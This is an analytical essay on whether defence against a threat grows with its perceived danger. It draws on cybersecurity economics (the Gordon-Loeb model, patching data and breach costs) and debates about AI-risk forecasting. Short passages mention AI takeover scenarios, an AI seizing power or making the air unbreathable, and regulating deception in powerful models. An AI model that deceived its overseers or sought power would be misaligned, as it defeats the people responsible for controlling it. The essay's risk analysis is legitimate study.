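# Does defensive investment rise with perceived lethality? Evidence from computer security and what it implies for AI safeguards

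## The claim and how it can be tested

Defensive investment is the money and labour people spend, and the delay and inconvenience they accept, to reduce harm from a threat. Examples include the money spent on a flood wall and the afternoon of work a company loses when it shuts down its computers to update them. Many people expect this investment to grow as a threat looks more deadly, and some expect the same with artificial intelligence (AI). In *People will try to make ASI*, a dialogue about AI risk, the character Bob expects humanity to "give a response with competence proportional to the magnitude of the issue".

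ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI with superhuman abilities at hacking, persuasion and acting on its own, among other things. The exchange comes from a longer dialogue, *Why I think AI will go poorly for humanity*, which puts the chance of human extinction within 15 years at 90 per cent. Bob's optimistic view was therefore written by someone who disagrees with it, but Bob argues in good faith and his reasoning is fairly common. He argues that an AI would need frightening abilities before it could take over, and that small catastrophes would come before large ones. At that point people would coordinate, because nobody wants to die. Bob also claims that any danger from AI will be obvious and widely accepted years ahead, and that people will then stop developing stronger systems. His friend Alice disputes all of this, partly by pointing to the record on nuclear weapons,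 pandemics and climate change.

An AI safeguard here is a measure by a developer or government that limits what a model can do or what people can use it for. If Bob is right, safeguards will tighten more or less by themselves as models become more dangerous. If he is wrong, someone has to arrange them in advance.

### Three versions of the claim

Bob's sentence could mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest reading gives little support to the strongest. The directional claim is that defence rises when perceived harm rises. The proportional claim is that defence rises by about the same factor as perceived harm, so a threat that seems ten times worse draws about ten times the effort. The sufficiency claim is that defence rises enough, and soon enough, that the harm it fails to prevent does not grow.

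An invented example shows how these quantities differ. A city faces a threat with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Its expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is 10 deaths a year. The city spends £1 million a year on defence, which halves the risk. Its residual loss, the expected loss that remains with the defence in place, is 5 deaths a year.

Now the threat grows until it could kill 10,000 people, and the city's officials know it. Without any defence, the expected loss would be 100 deaths a year. The officials double the budget to £2 million. If each £1 million halves the remaining risk, the residual loss is 25 deaths a year. The directional claim holds, because the officials saw a worse threat and spent more. The proportional claim fails, because spending doubled while the harm rose tenfold. The sufficiency claim also fails, because the residual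 loss is five times what it was.

Spending in exact proportion would not settle the matter either, because the outcome depends on how much the money reduces the risk. The table compares the first assumption with a more pessimistic one, under which £1 million still halves the risk, but £2 million cuts it only to a third of its original level and £10 million to an eleventh.

| Yearly spending after the threat grows tenfold | Residual deaths a year if each £1 million halves the risk | Residual deaths a year on the gloomier assumption |
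|---|---|---|
| £1 million (no change) | 50 | 50 |
| £2 million | 25 | 33 |
| £10 million (exact proportion) | 0.1 | 9 |

Under the more pessimistic assumption, a city that responds in exact proportion to the threat still ends up with nearly twice its old residual loss, and would need to spend £19 million to get back to 5 deaths a year. Under the more optimistic one, about £4.3 million would be enough. Proportional defence can therefore be too little or more than enough. Bob speaks of competence, which is harder to measure than money, but the two columns can be read as the same budgets spent more and less competently.

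Delay also adds deaths, even if the city's eventual response is adequate. Suppose the city needs to spend £4.3 million but spends £1 million a year for two years before reaching that level. The expected deaths during those two years are 50 a year instead of 5, or 90 extra in total.

Perceived lethality is how much death or comparable harm decision-makers believe a threat could cause, which may differ from what it does cause. If the officials think the threat has tripled when it has grown tenfold, and they triple the budget, their response is exactly proportional to their belief. But even under the more favorable assumption, the residual loss rises from 5 deaths a year to more than 12. Bob therefore also needs his companion claim that the danger will be obvious years ahead, because otherwise people could respond to AI exactly as he expects and still fall short.

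### Elasticity of defence

Economists describe how strongly one quantity responds to another with an elasticity. The elasticity of defence is the percentage rise in defensive investment for each 1 per cent rise in perceived harm. For large changes the calculation uses logarithms: take the logarithm of the factor by which spending rose and divide it by the logarithm of the factor by which perceived harm rose. For the city that doubled its budget against a tenfold threat, this gives

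ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.69 / 2.30 ≈ 0.30

An elasticity of 1 means that spending rises in exact proportion to the threat, and zero means that it doesn't respond at all. Any positive number supports the directional claim. At a constant elasticity of 0.30, spending falls further behind as the threat grows. A threat a hundred times worse leads to about four times the spending, and a threat a thousand times worse leads to about eight times.

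The elasticity needed for sufficiency depends on how well the defence works. The city needed about 0.64 on the more optimistic assumption and about 1.28 on the more pessimistic one, so testing the sufficiency claim requires knowing the defence's effectiveness as well as how much people spend on it.

Gordon and Loeb introduced computer security's standard model of that relationship in 2002, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates it. An attack comes with probability *p*, succeeds with probability *v* and costs the firm ℓ, so the expected loss is *vp*ℓ. Spending *z* on security lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), which leaves a residual expected loss of *S*(*z*, *v*)*p*ℓ. The firm chooses *z* to maximise the reduction in expected loss minus *z*. For both families of curve that Gordon and Loeb examined,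 the best *z* never exceeds 1/e, about 37 per cent, of the expected loss without that spending. A firm that follows the model deliberately accepts some residual loss, because past a certain point each extra pound spent on security reduces the expected loss by less than a pound.

### Patches, worms and data breaches

Programmers make mistakes when they write software, and some of those mistakes let an outsider take control of a computer or read what is on it. A patch is a software update that removes a known flaw, and patching means installing it. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, compares patching to servicing a company's vehicles, a routine expense that prevents costly breakdowns.

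Even a free patch takes work and can disrupt operations. Staff may have to test it, wait for a time when they can shut the system down, and update other programs that depend on the one they are changing. Sometimes the patch goes wrong and causes further downtime. Waiting is also risky, usually more so once a flaw becomes public and attackers start writing tools to exploit it. Souppaya and Scarfone list four ways to respond to a flaw: accept the risk, mitigate it (for example, by patching), transfer part of it (for example, through insurance), or avoid it by removing the software. An organisation that does nothing has accepted the risk by default. Patching speed is therefore a fair measure of defensive investment, because a manager who patches early has chosen to bear the disruption sooner.

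A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone having to run it, whereas a virus must attach itself to another program or file to spread. Because worms don't depend on human action, a single release can infect thousands of machines within minutes, according to IEEE's reference page *Computer worms*. IEEE adds that worms consistently exploit known flaws for which patches already exist. This makes worms useful for studying defence, since most victims could have protected themselves beforehand but did not.

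Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the US telecommunications company, defines a data breach as an incident in which someone is confirmed to have obtained data without authorisation. Flooding a website with traffic until it stops working is an incident but usually not a breach. The British government's yearly survey asks more broadly about any "breach or attack", and most of what businesses report is phishing, meaning fraudulent emails and websites. Counts from the two sources are therefore not comparable.

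### Why computer security is a useful test

The first advantage is that there are many attacks to study. In the latest edition of its report, Verizon analysed more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, at organisations in 145 countries. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, found that 43 per cent of businesses, or about 612,000 firms, reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Anyone studying responses to nuclear war or engineered pandemics has only a handful of cases, many of them near misses.

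Second, the events have known dates, including a vendor's announcement of a flaw, its release of a patch, and the arrival of any worm that follows. *Security Holes . . . Who Cares?* tracked the response to serious flaws discovered in July 2002 in OpenSSL, software that websites use to encrypt their traffic. The study picked out a set of vulnerable servers as soon as the flaws became public and probed each one regularly in the following weeks to see whether its administrator had applied a fix. A worm that exploited the flaws appeared that September, so the study could observe how administrators responded both before and after its arrival.

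Third, as that study shows, an outsider can often observe the defence without asking the defender. Since 2013 a free tool called ZMap has made it practical to send a message to all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the internet's older numbering scheme. Follow-up scans can then identify the software running on many of the machines that respond. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) counted 307 research papers based directly on ZMap data. A single pass misses about 2.7 per cent of web servers, and some networks block scanners, though even in the worst cases this hides less than 5 per cent of services. Scans miss more when they check only standard ports (a port is a numbered entrance to a machine), because only 3 per cent of services using the web's basic protocol are on the standard one. These gaps matter less for following the same machines over time than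 for counting every machine.

Accurate measurements of defence can still mislead. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, while the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. But the median organisation also had 50 per cent more of these flaws to patch. As a rough calculation, an organisation that went from 100 flaws to 150 would have fixed 38 in the first year and 39 in the second. Measuring defence by the share of flaws fixed would therefore show a fall, even though the number fixed barely changed.

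### Where it is a poor test

Most cyberattacks do little damage, and most victims recover quickly. When DSIT and the Home Office surveyed British businesses about their most disruptive breach or attack, 87 per cent said they were back to normal within 24 hours, and 72 per cent said it took no time at all. By the businesses' own estimates, the median cost was £0 and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Among attacks with a concrete outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files, the median was £560. The survey covers only attacks that businesses noticed and were willing to report, and it captures rare, very expensive cases poorly, so these figures understate the total harm, though they probably describe the ordinary case well enough.

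This complicates the test in Bob's favour. If a threat costs a business nothing, doing little about it is a proportionate response, so low spending on security is not evidence against his claim. (In fact, 61 per cent of the affected businesses took some step to prevent a repeat.) To test his claim, we need to know whether businesses defend themselves more when the threat gets worse, and how much more.

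Losses from cyberattacks are mostly financial, but hospitals are the main exception. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, found 132 distinct harms to patients in 59 published studies and another 184 in Reddit posts. They cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death from a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospital trust's investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called it the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. Other deaths have surely gone unconfirmed, but the recorded attacks still cover a narrow range of lethality,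 so an elasticity estimated from attacks that cost between a few hundred pounds and a few hundred million is a weak guide to threats that could kill thousands of people.

The ability to recover matters as much as the kind of loss. A company that restores its files from a backup can learn from the attack and buy better protection before the next one, but there is no second attempt after a catastrophe that kills most of the people who would have learned from it. People also tend to keep what they cannot protect off the internet. This caution is a defensive investment too, since it gives up convenience for safety, but scanners don't detect it.

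It is hard to know the net effect of these differences. Higher stakes might produce a stronger response than any recorded in computer security, but rarer events and slower feedback might produce a weaker one.

### What might drive defence

There are three competing explanations for how much defenders spend. The first, which is Bob's view, is that they respond to the harm a threat could do, whoever would suffer it and whether or not it has happened yet. The second is that organisations protect themselves against their own losses and neglect externalities, the costs of their decisions that fall on other people. The third is that most investment comes after an attack or accident, and that interest may fade as the memory does.

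In many ordinary cases all three views predict the same thing, because a company that has just lost a lot of its own money to a dangerous attack has every reason to spend on defence. The views can be tested against each other when a threat could kill many people outside the company but has not yet killed anyone, because only the view that defensive spending rises with danger predicts a large response.

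## The case that societies respond in proportion to danger

The philosopher Stefan Schubert was one of the first to defend at length the view that societies respond in proportion to danger, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argues that people who forecast a disaster often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent it. He calls this error sleepwalk bias, because the forecasters assume that everyone will sleepwalk into the disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to fail to head off a revolution. Later forecasters expected the world to run out of resources, or computers to break down at the start of the year 2000 because many of them stored years as two digits. Schubert thinks that most or all of these disasters could have happened, and that determined and ingenious people prevented them.

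He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and forecasters confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. The confusion can be useful, because a flat prediction of disaster may frighten people into preventing it, whereas a warning is easy to dismiss when everyone knows that somebody will act.

Schubert concludes only that we have one reason to worry somewhat less about existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. People who study those risks may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected, and an optimistic forecast could also defeat itself if it persuaded them to relax. Readers responded with disasters that people failed to avert, including the First World War, which followed more than a month of crisis, and the 2008 financial crash. Schubert replied that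 he had never denied such cases, and that his claim was about how common people think they are. Nobody in the discussion had a representative sample of old predictions to test that claim. Hand-picked examples show that societies sometimes avert disasters and sometimes don't, but they are little evidence of how often.

The optimists' reasoning, in Schubert's version and in later ones, depends on four premises:

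- People see the danger while there is still time to act.
- The people who see it are able to act.
- The defences they put in place reduce the harm.
- Those who would pay for the defences have good reason to do so.

If these hold, and hold more firmly as the danger grows, the directional claim follows. None of the optimists estimates an elasticity, and they say little about exact proportion. They mostly want to show that people will do enough to prevent the worst, which is closer to the sufficiency claim.

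Schubert later listed circumstances that make sleepwalking into disaster more likely, and each undermines a premise of this argument. The disaster may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than their immediate concerns. The groups that need to cooperate may be in conflict or may free-ride on each other's efforts. The problem may also be technically harder than anyone thought.

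### Seeing the danger in time

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett applied this reasoning to AI in November 2023. He wrote that stories of AI catastrophe usually assume an "inattentive humanity". In one such story, from 2022, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had found this implausible because people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, whereas the virus would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, and leading AI scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction, even though AI had so far done little harm and barely affected the economy.

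He expected the response to grow stricter, because AI would improve noticeably over several years and researchers would have time to study the dangers of individual models and demonstrate them to everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm", an event that would show everyone that it was time to act and that acting was acceptable. Barnett linked this to Yudkowsky's older scenario in which a small team in a basement builds a program that improves itself to superhuman level within weeks or hours, with few visible effects beforehand. By 2023 AI was a large public industry, and Barnett thought this scenario very unlikely. But one of his readers still thought the final stage of progress would more likely take months than years, which would leave legislators little time even if they were watching closely.

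The events of 2023 are also better evidence of attention than of defence. Another reader called the summit's declaration very vague and noted that it barely mentioned controlling AI. Signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a government, so it hardly counts as defensive investment.

### Acting on it

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a June 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with pessimists that governments prepared badly for Covid-19 and moved late. But it argues that the pessimists underestimated how strongly people would react once they saw the danger. On 1 March one forum member had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths, and behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown. By the time of the post, forecasters at the firm Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at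 1 per cent, and compliance in Britain had exceeded expectations.

The post calls this the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, mock Latin for "We who are about to die don't want to". It is a short-term aversion to danger that is stronger than many forecasters had assumed, but it involves little planning and doesn't last once the threat stops being imminent.

If feedback is quick enough, the effect might even regulate itself. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In the United States R hovered around 1, and the post suggests that people stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell. This is the closest the optimists' case comes to Bob's picture of a response that matches the threat. But holding R at 1 only keeps new infections at their current level. Residual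 loss stops growing, as the sufficiency claim requires, but people keep dying at the same rate. Reducing infections took some planning as well as fear, and the post credits European lockdowns with pushing R to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The post acknowledges that the outcome depended heavily on the virus. Before people changed their behaviour, each case led to about three or four others. If the figure had been 1.5 to 2, the same late reaction would have worked perfectly, and if it had been 8, the reaction would clearly have failed. Early data also suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of infected people would need hospital treatment, several times later estimates, so people may have been reacting to a threat that looked worse than it was. Societies may also respond better to a pandemic than to dangerous AI, because people remember earlier diseases and feel an instinctive disgust at contagion, but have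 nothing similar to prepare them for AI. The post describes a possible AI crisis in which people ignore warnings and small disasters for a couple of years and then suddenly demand bans, either just in time or just too late. One commenter doubted that such bans would be useful for more than several years, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware.

Barnett expects more foresight from governments. He put the chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035 at 60 to 90 per cent. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation or check its answers with a second model acting as a lie detector. If deception proved very hard to catch, he expects that researchers would produce evidence of that and regulators would adjust the rules.

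He concedes, though, that governments could act aggressively and still do little about the risk of extinction if they designed the rules badly. He cites the US copyright law of 1998, which Congress passed to crack down on piracy. It banned people from breaking digital locks even when they were not infringing anyone's copyright, and some critics say it discouraged research on encryption and so made computers less secure. A strict law of this kind would count as a large defensive investment but might prevent very little harm.

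Other readers doubted that regulation was coming "by default". People worried about AI had campaigned for the measures of 2023, so they could not show what would have happened without the campaigning. Barnett thought the timing suggested that impressive language models had prompted the measures, and he saw little value in predicting a world without campaigners, since they would almost certainly continue. That is a reasonable way to forecast policy, but it doesn't help much in judging Bob's claim that the danger itself produces the response.

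### Whether defence works

Even a prompt and well-designed response can fail if attackers have too great an advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues that new technology has seldom given them one. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The price of sequencing a human genome fell about a million-fold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of population, show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. Tabarrok tentatively attributes this stability to every attacker's need to defend as well, since hackers need good security and invaders have to hold what they take.

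By Tabarrok's figures, the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, which compounds to nearly a fivefold rise. He says this is in line with the growth of the economy plus the growing share of it that is online. This is doubtful, because almost none of the economy was online in 1980 and the online part has surely grown far more than fivefold. If so, the budget lagged well behind the value at stake. However, private firms pay for much of the defence, and their spending may have grown faster.

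A later post, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, gives an economic reason for stability. Suppose that $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The carrier's owner will buy any countermeasure that neutralises the drones for less than $10 billion, so the more a new weapon threatens, the more defences become worth buying. A commenter on Tabarrok's post similarly argued that firms invest in software security until attacking them is no longer profitable, and that if cyberattacks became vastly more powerful, people would spend more time making their code less faulty, as they have before.

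This reasoning sets an upper limit on what a defender would pay, but it doesn't guarantee that an effective countermeasure exists at any price. Firms that follow Gordon and Loeb's model would also spend much less than that limit.

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, thinks companies have underinvested in security because attacks haven't cost them very much, so they probably have a backlog of cheap fixes to make if attacks get worse. Technology firms could lose trillions of dollars in market value if AI defeated common security measures, and Apple could in theory get an urgent update onto half of all iPhones in a day or so. Gooen therefore doubts that human hackers using AI will cause sustained damage of more than $1 trillion a year, though he can easily see $10 billion to $100 billion. He says he wrote quickly, and he isn't a specialist. He treats an AI that tries to seize power as a separate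 danger.

The iPhone is a better than typical example, since the median organisation in Verizon's data needed more than a month. The backlog is also a problem for Bob's argument. It exists only because firms did not buy cheap protection while worse attacks were still possible, which suggests that they wait for losses before they invest.

One of Tabarrok's readers also pointed out a more basic weakness in his evidence, which is that people put valuable things online only when they can mostly defend them. Online shopping depends on a form of encryption that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, which experts widely thought impossible until it was invented in the 1970s. Without it, the internet would be much smaller and less important, but an observer could still find it mostly safe. Stable losses are therefore weak evidence of whether attack or defence has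 gained ground. An optimist can answer that keeping things offline is itself a defence, so people were adapting to the danger all along. That answer works for bank records, but people have to breathe, so they can't keep themselves out of reach of an engineered virus in the same way.

Even if the balance between offense and defense is stable on average, that may not be enough to protect a society. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that an attacker needs only a temporary advantage, because a society wiped out by a stronger state doesn't benefit if the balance later recovers. He adds that an AI might not have to defend itself against its own weapons, for example if it made the air unbreathable. He also notes that the deadliest wars have grown deadlier since 1600, although one of his readers attributed this to more of the world fighting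 at the same time.

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt. 1* observes that people usually make a technology safer by trial and error, releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong, and argues that we can't really do this with potentially catastrophic technologies. Tabarrok puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to break the historical pattern. That is a fair demand of a forecast, but a government has reason to take precautions on much weaker evidence.

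### Who has reason to pay

Self-interest is perhaps the strongest part of the optimists' case. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who imagines a United States that cares nothing for foreigners or future generations. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would still save, on average, 3 million of its 300 million citizens. MacAskill thinks this would be worth many trillions of dollars to the country, so neglecting the risk would be wildly irrational even on selfish grounds.

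Businesses have reasons for caution too. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test. The software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

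Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulators often enforce this caution and can extend it when new dangers appear. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices fell suddenly, and automated trading may have played a part. Regulators then introduced rules requiring circuit breakers that halt trading.

Some of these examples are less reassuring than they look, because the sepsis tool failed in hospitals that were already using it and the curbs on trading came after the crash. The people being cautious are also those who would suffer or be held responsible for a mistake, so their caution does not restrain someone who wants to cause harm.

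A commenter on the Covid-19 post raised a similar doubt about the pandemic. Staying at home protected the person who did it as well as other people, and the commenter feared that people would not react as strongly to risks where precautions lack this personal benefit. MacAskill's argument is a partial reply, since extinction would also kill those who refused to pay. But it applies most clearly to a large country acting as one decision-maker. A company that delays a profitable model bears the whole cost of the delay and receives a tiny share of the benefit.

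### What sceptical forecasters expected

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe and 11 who feared that it would. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that after eight weeks of discussion the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant put it at 20 per cent. The paper lists whether society would respond adequately among the groups' main disagreements.

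The sceptics expected AI safety to receive a lot of attention, and guardrails to follow by default. They thought that governments usually regulated effectively, and that social and political systems would adjust once AI began to do harm. One sceptic, under the alias James, compared humanity to an immune system. A harmful incident by 2030 would not be enough to raise James's forecast, because it would also provoke people to address the problem. James also described a "warning paradox", in which a low forecast was reasonable partly because safety researchers were so worried.

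The concerned group replied that the world had come close to nuclear war several times and had responded poorly to climate change. They said regulation usually arrives after the first problems. One of them argued that a company would accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it had a much larger chance of becoming rich.

Some of the concerned participants came to think they had underrated society's response. Six lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them cited reactions by policymakers and the public. One went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another had not really included regulation in the original estimate. Schubert describes this omission, but the evidence here comes from three people during an unusually eventful spring.

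The sceptics' confidence in society had limits. If AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3 per cent, more than ten times the group's starting figure. Oddly, four of the seven concerned participants who considered this question in depth would become less worried, perhaps because they thought the deaths would force governments to act. (On a quicker version of the question, six of eight would become more worried.)

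The sceptics' low forecasts rested only partly on faith in safeguards. Sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be very hard, and their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, whose forecast was about one in a thousand, said that current safeguards did not seem sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Blake guessed that the effort would be "haphazard and partially effective".

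## The case that defence follows the defender's own losses

MacAskill imagines a whole country acting as one decision-maker. In computer security, individual organisations make most of the decisions. The second view of what drives defence is that each organisation mainly weighs how much it would lose in an attack. On this view, harm to customers or strangers counts only to the extent that the organisation loses from it too, for example through lawsuits or lost sales.

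Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, estimated these costs from a private database of 12,000 incidents. *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the typical cost to an American company at about $200,000, roughly what such a company spent on information security in a year. This covers investigating the breach, notifying and supporting customers, identity theft insurance and legal action. Most incidents cost less than 0.4 per cent of the company's yearly revenue. For comparison, Romanosky cites an estimate that businesses lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud.

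He concluded that businesses "lack a strong incentive" to spend more on protecting data, though he allowed that they might already be doing the right thing. In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) drew the blunter lesson that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. But the technology news site eWeek reported that Romanosky also thought very high losses would give a company a strong reason to improve its security. On this view, defence rises with the danger to the defender.

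A typical incident is a poor guide to what a firm should expect to lose, because a few incidents cost far more than the rest. A 2013 breach cost the US retailer Target at least $291 million, according to eWeek. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses a later version of Romanosky's database, puts the median loss between 2015 and 2024 at $603,000 and the mean at $14 million. Differences in company size explain part of that gap, but even among firms with less than $100 million in revenue, the median was $357,000 and the 95th percentile was $9.1 million. Expected loss depends on the mean, so a manager who budgets for the typical incident will spend too little to protect the company, even counting only its own losses.

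Incidents have also become more expensive. Cyentia Institute found that the median loss, adjusted for inflation, rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, or from 0.08 to 0.65 per cent of the victim's revenue. Over the same period, a firm's chance of suffering an incident in a given year rose from 2.5 to 9.3 per cent. The study covers only incidents that became public, and new disclosure laws probably explain some of the rise in frequency. Still, firms that respond to their own losses now have much more reason to spend than they did in 2008.

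The financial industry seems to have responded in this way. *The drivers of cyber risk*, a study of more than 100,000 incidents, finds that financial firms face more attacks than others but lose less on average, and attributes the lower losses to their proportionately greater spending on security. Banks have an obvious interest in keeping thieves away from money, but Bob would also expect them to defend themselves well, so their example doesn't favour either view.

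### How much a self-interested firm should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, show how much a firm that counts only its own losses should spend. They combine the cost of a successful attack and the chance that someone attempts one into a single potential loss *L*. The firm then chooses its spending *z* to maximise

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

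where *v* and *S*(*z*, *v*) are, as before, the chances that an attack succeeds without and with the spending. The firm should stop when one more dollar would save exactly one dollar of expected loss, and where it stops depends on the shape of *S*.

Two shapes give very different answers, and they are the same two that the invented city faced earlier. In each, *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys, and the examples below set it at 0.0001 and *v* at 0.5. The slow curve is

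*S* = *v*/(*az* + 1)

Here the first $10,000 halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and later spending achieves less and less. One more dollar reduces the expected loss by *avL*/(*az* + 1)², and setting this equal to 1 gives the best level of spending:

*z*\* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

Substituting *z*\* into the curve gives a residual loss of √(*vL*/*a*). If the potential loss grows a hundredfold, the residual loss grows tenfold and spending grows by a little more than tenfold.

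The halving curve is

*S* = *v*^(*az* + 1)

With these values, every further $10,000 halves whatever chance of success remains. The same calculation gives

*z*\* = ln(−*avL* ln *v*)/(−*a* ln *v*)

and a residual loss of 1/(−*a* ln *v*). This last expression doesn't contain *L*, so the firm ends up with the same residual loss however large the threat becomes.

The table shows what each firm would do if its potential loss rose from $1 million to $100 million.

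| | Potential loss of $1 million | Potential loss of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without spending | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Slow curve: best spending | $60,700 | $697,000 |
| Slow curve: residual loss | $70,700 | $707,000 |
| Halving curve: best spending | $51,200 | $117,600 |
| Halving curve: residual loss | $14,400 | $14,400 |

Both firms spend more as the threat grows, so the directional claim holds, but neither spends close to a hundred times as much. The elasticity of defence is about 0.53 on the slow curve and 0.18 on the halving curve. Only the firm on the halving curve stays safe, and it responds less because its spending is so effective that it needs little more.

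Exactly proportional spending would be a bad choice for either firm. On the slow curve, the firm would spend $6.07 million, $5.4 million more than its best choice, and prevent only about $625,000 of additional loss. Its residual loss would be about $82,000, still above the original $70,700, so the spending wouldn't quite satisfy the sufficiency claim. On the halving curve, proportional spending would be $5.1 million, more than 40 times what the firm needs to keep its residual loss unchanged.

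A low elasticity in real data therefore doesn't show that defenders are neglecting a threat. They may have found a defence that works, or they may have rationally accepted a larger loss.

### When a worse threat lowers spending

A more capable attacker may raise *v*, the chance that an attack gets through, as well as the potential loss, and then even the directional claim can fail. Gordon and Loeb give an example that uses the halving curve's formula with *a* at 0.00001 and a potential loss of $400,000. The firm should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. By the same formula, it should spend about $47,000 at 50 per cent but nothing at 80 per cent, although the expected loss has risen from $200,000 to $320,000.

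The reason is that under this formula very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb mention a company's plan to sell one of its divisions. So many people may know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved. A firm in this position understands the danger but has no defence worth buying.

Spending can also fall as the chance of a breach rises when the weakest systems are cheap to fix. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, describes an invented appliance manufacturer in this position. The company should spend $4 million on a database worth $100 million with a 20 per cent chance of a breach, but only $3 million on an equally valuable database with an 80 per cent chance, because the first few million dollars remove nearly all of the risk.

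### The 37 per cent ceiling

For the halving curve, the ratio of best spending to expected loss is ln *x*/*x*, where *x* stands for −*avL* ln *v*. This ratio has a ceiling of 1/e, or about 37 per cent, which it reaches when *x* equals e. The slow curve has a lower ceiling of 25 per cent, which the firm reaches only when *avL* is 4. The slow curve belongs to a wider family in which *az* + 1 is raised to some power, and the ceiling approaches 37 per cent as that power increases.

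The firms in the table spend far less than this. When the potential loss is $1 million, their best spending is 12 per cent of the expected loss under the slow curve and 10 per cent under the halving curve. When the potential loss is $100 million, the shares fall to 1.4 and 0.2 per cent.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every curve that satisfied their general assumptions. In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. His curve is

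*S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*

where *b* is the price of complete protection. Once the firm has spent that much, the chance of a successful attack is zero. As *k* approaches 2, the highest possible share approaches 50 per cent. In that case complete protection costs about as much as the expected loss, and the firm stops roughly halfway, with three-quarters of the risk gone. Gordon and Loeb had assumed that no amount of money could make protection perfect, so Willemson also explained how to replace the end of his curve with one that only approaches zero. The result still holds.

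He then dropped a requirement about how smoothly the curve bends, which lets *k* approach 1. The optimal level of spending can then come arbitrarily close to the entire expected loss. With *k* near 1 the curve is almost a straight line, so each dollar buys nearly as much protection as the last, and the firm has little reason to stop until the threat is gone.

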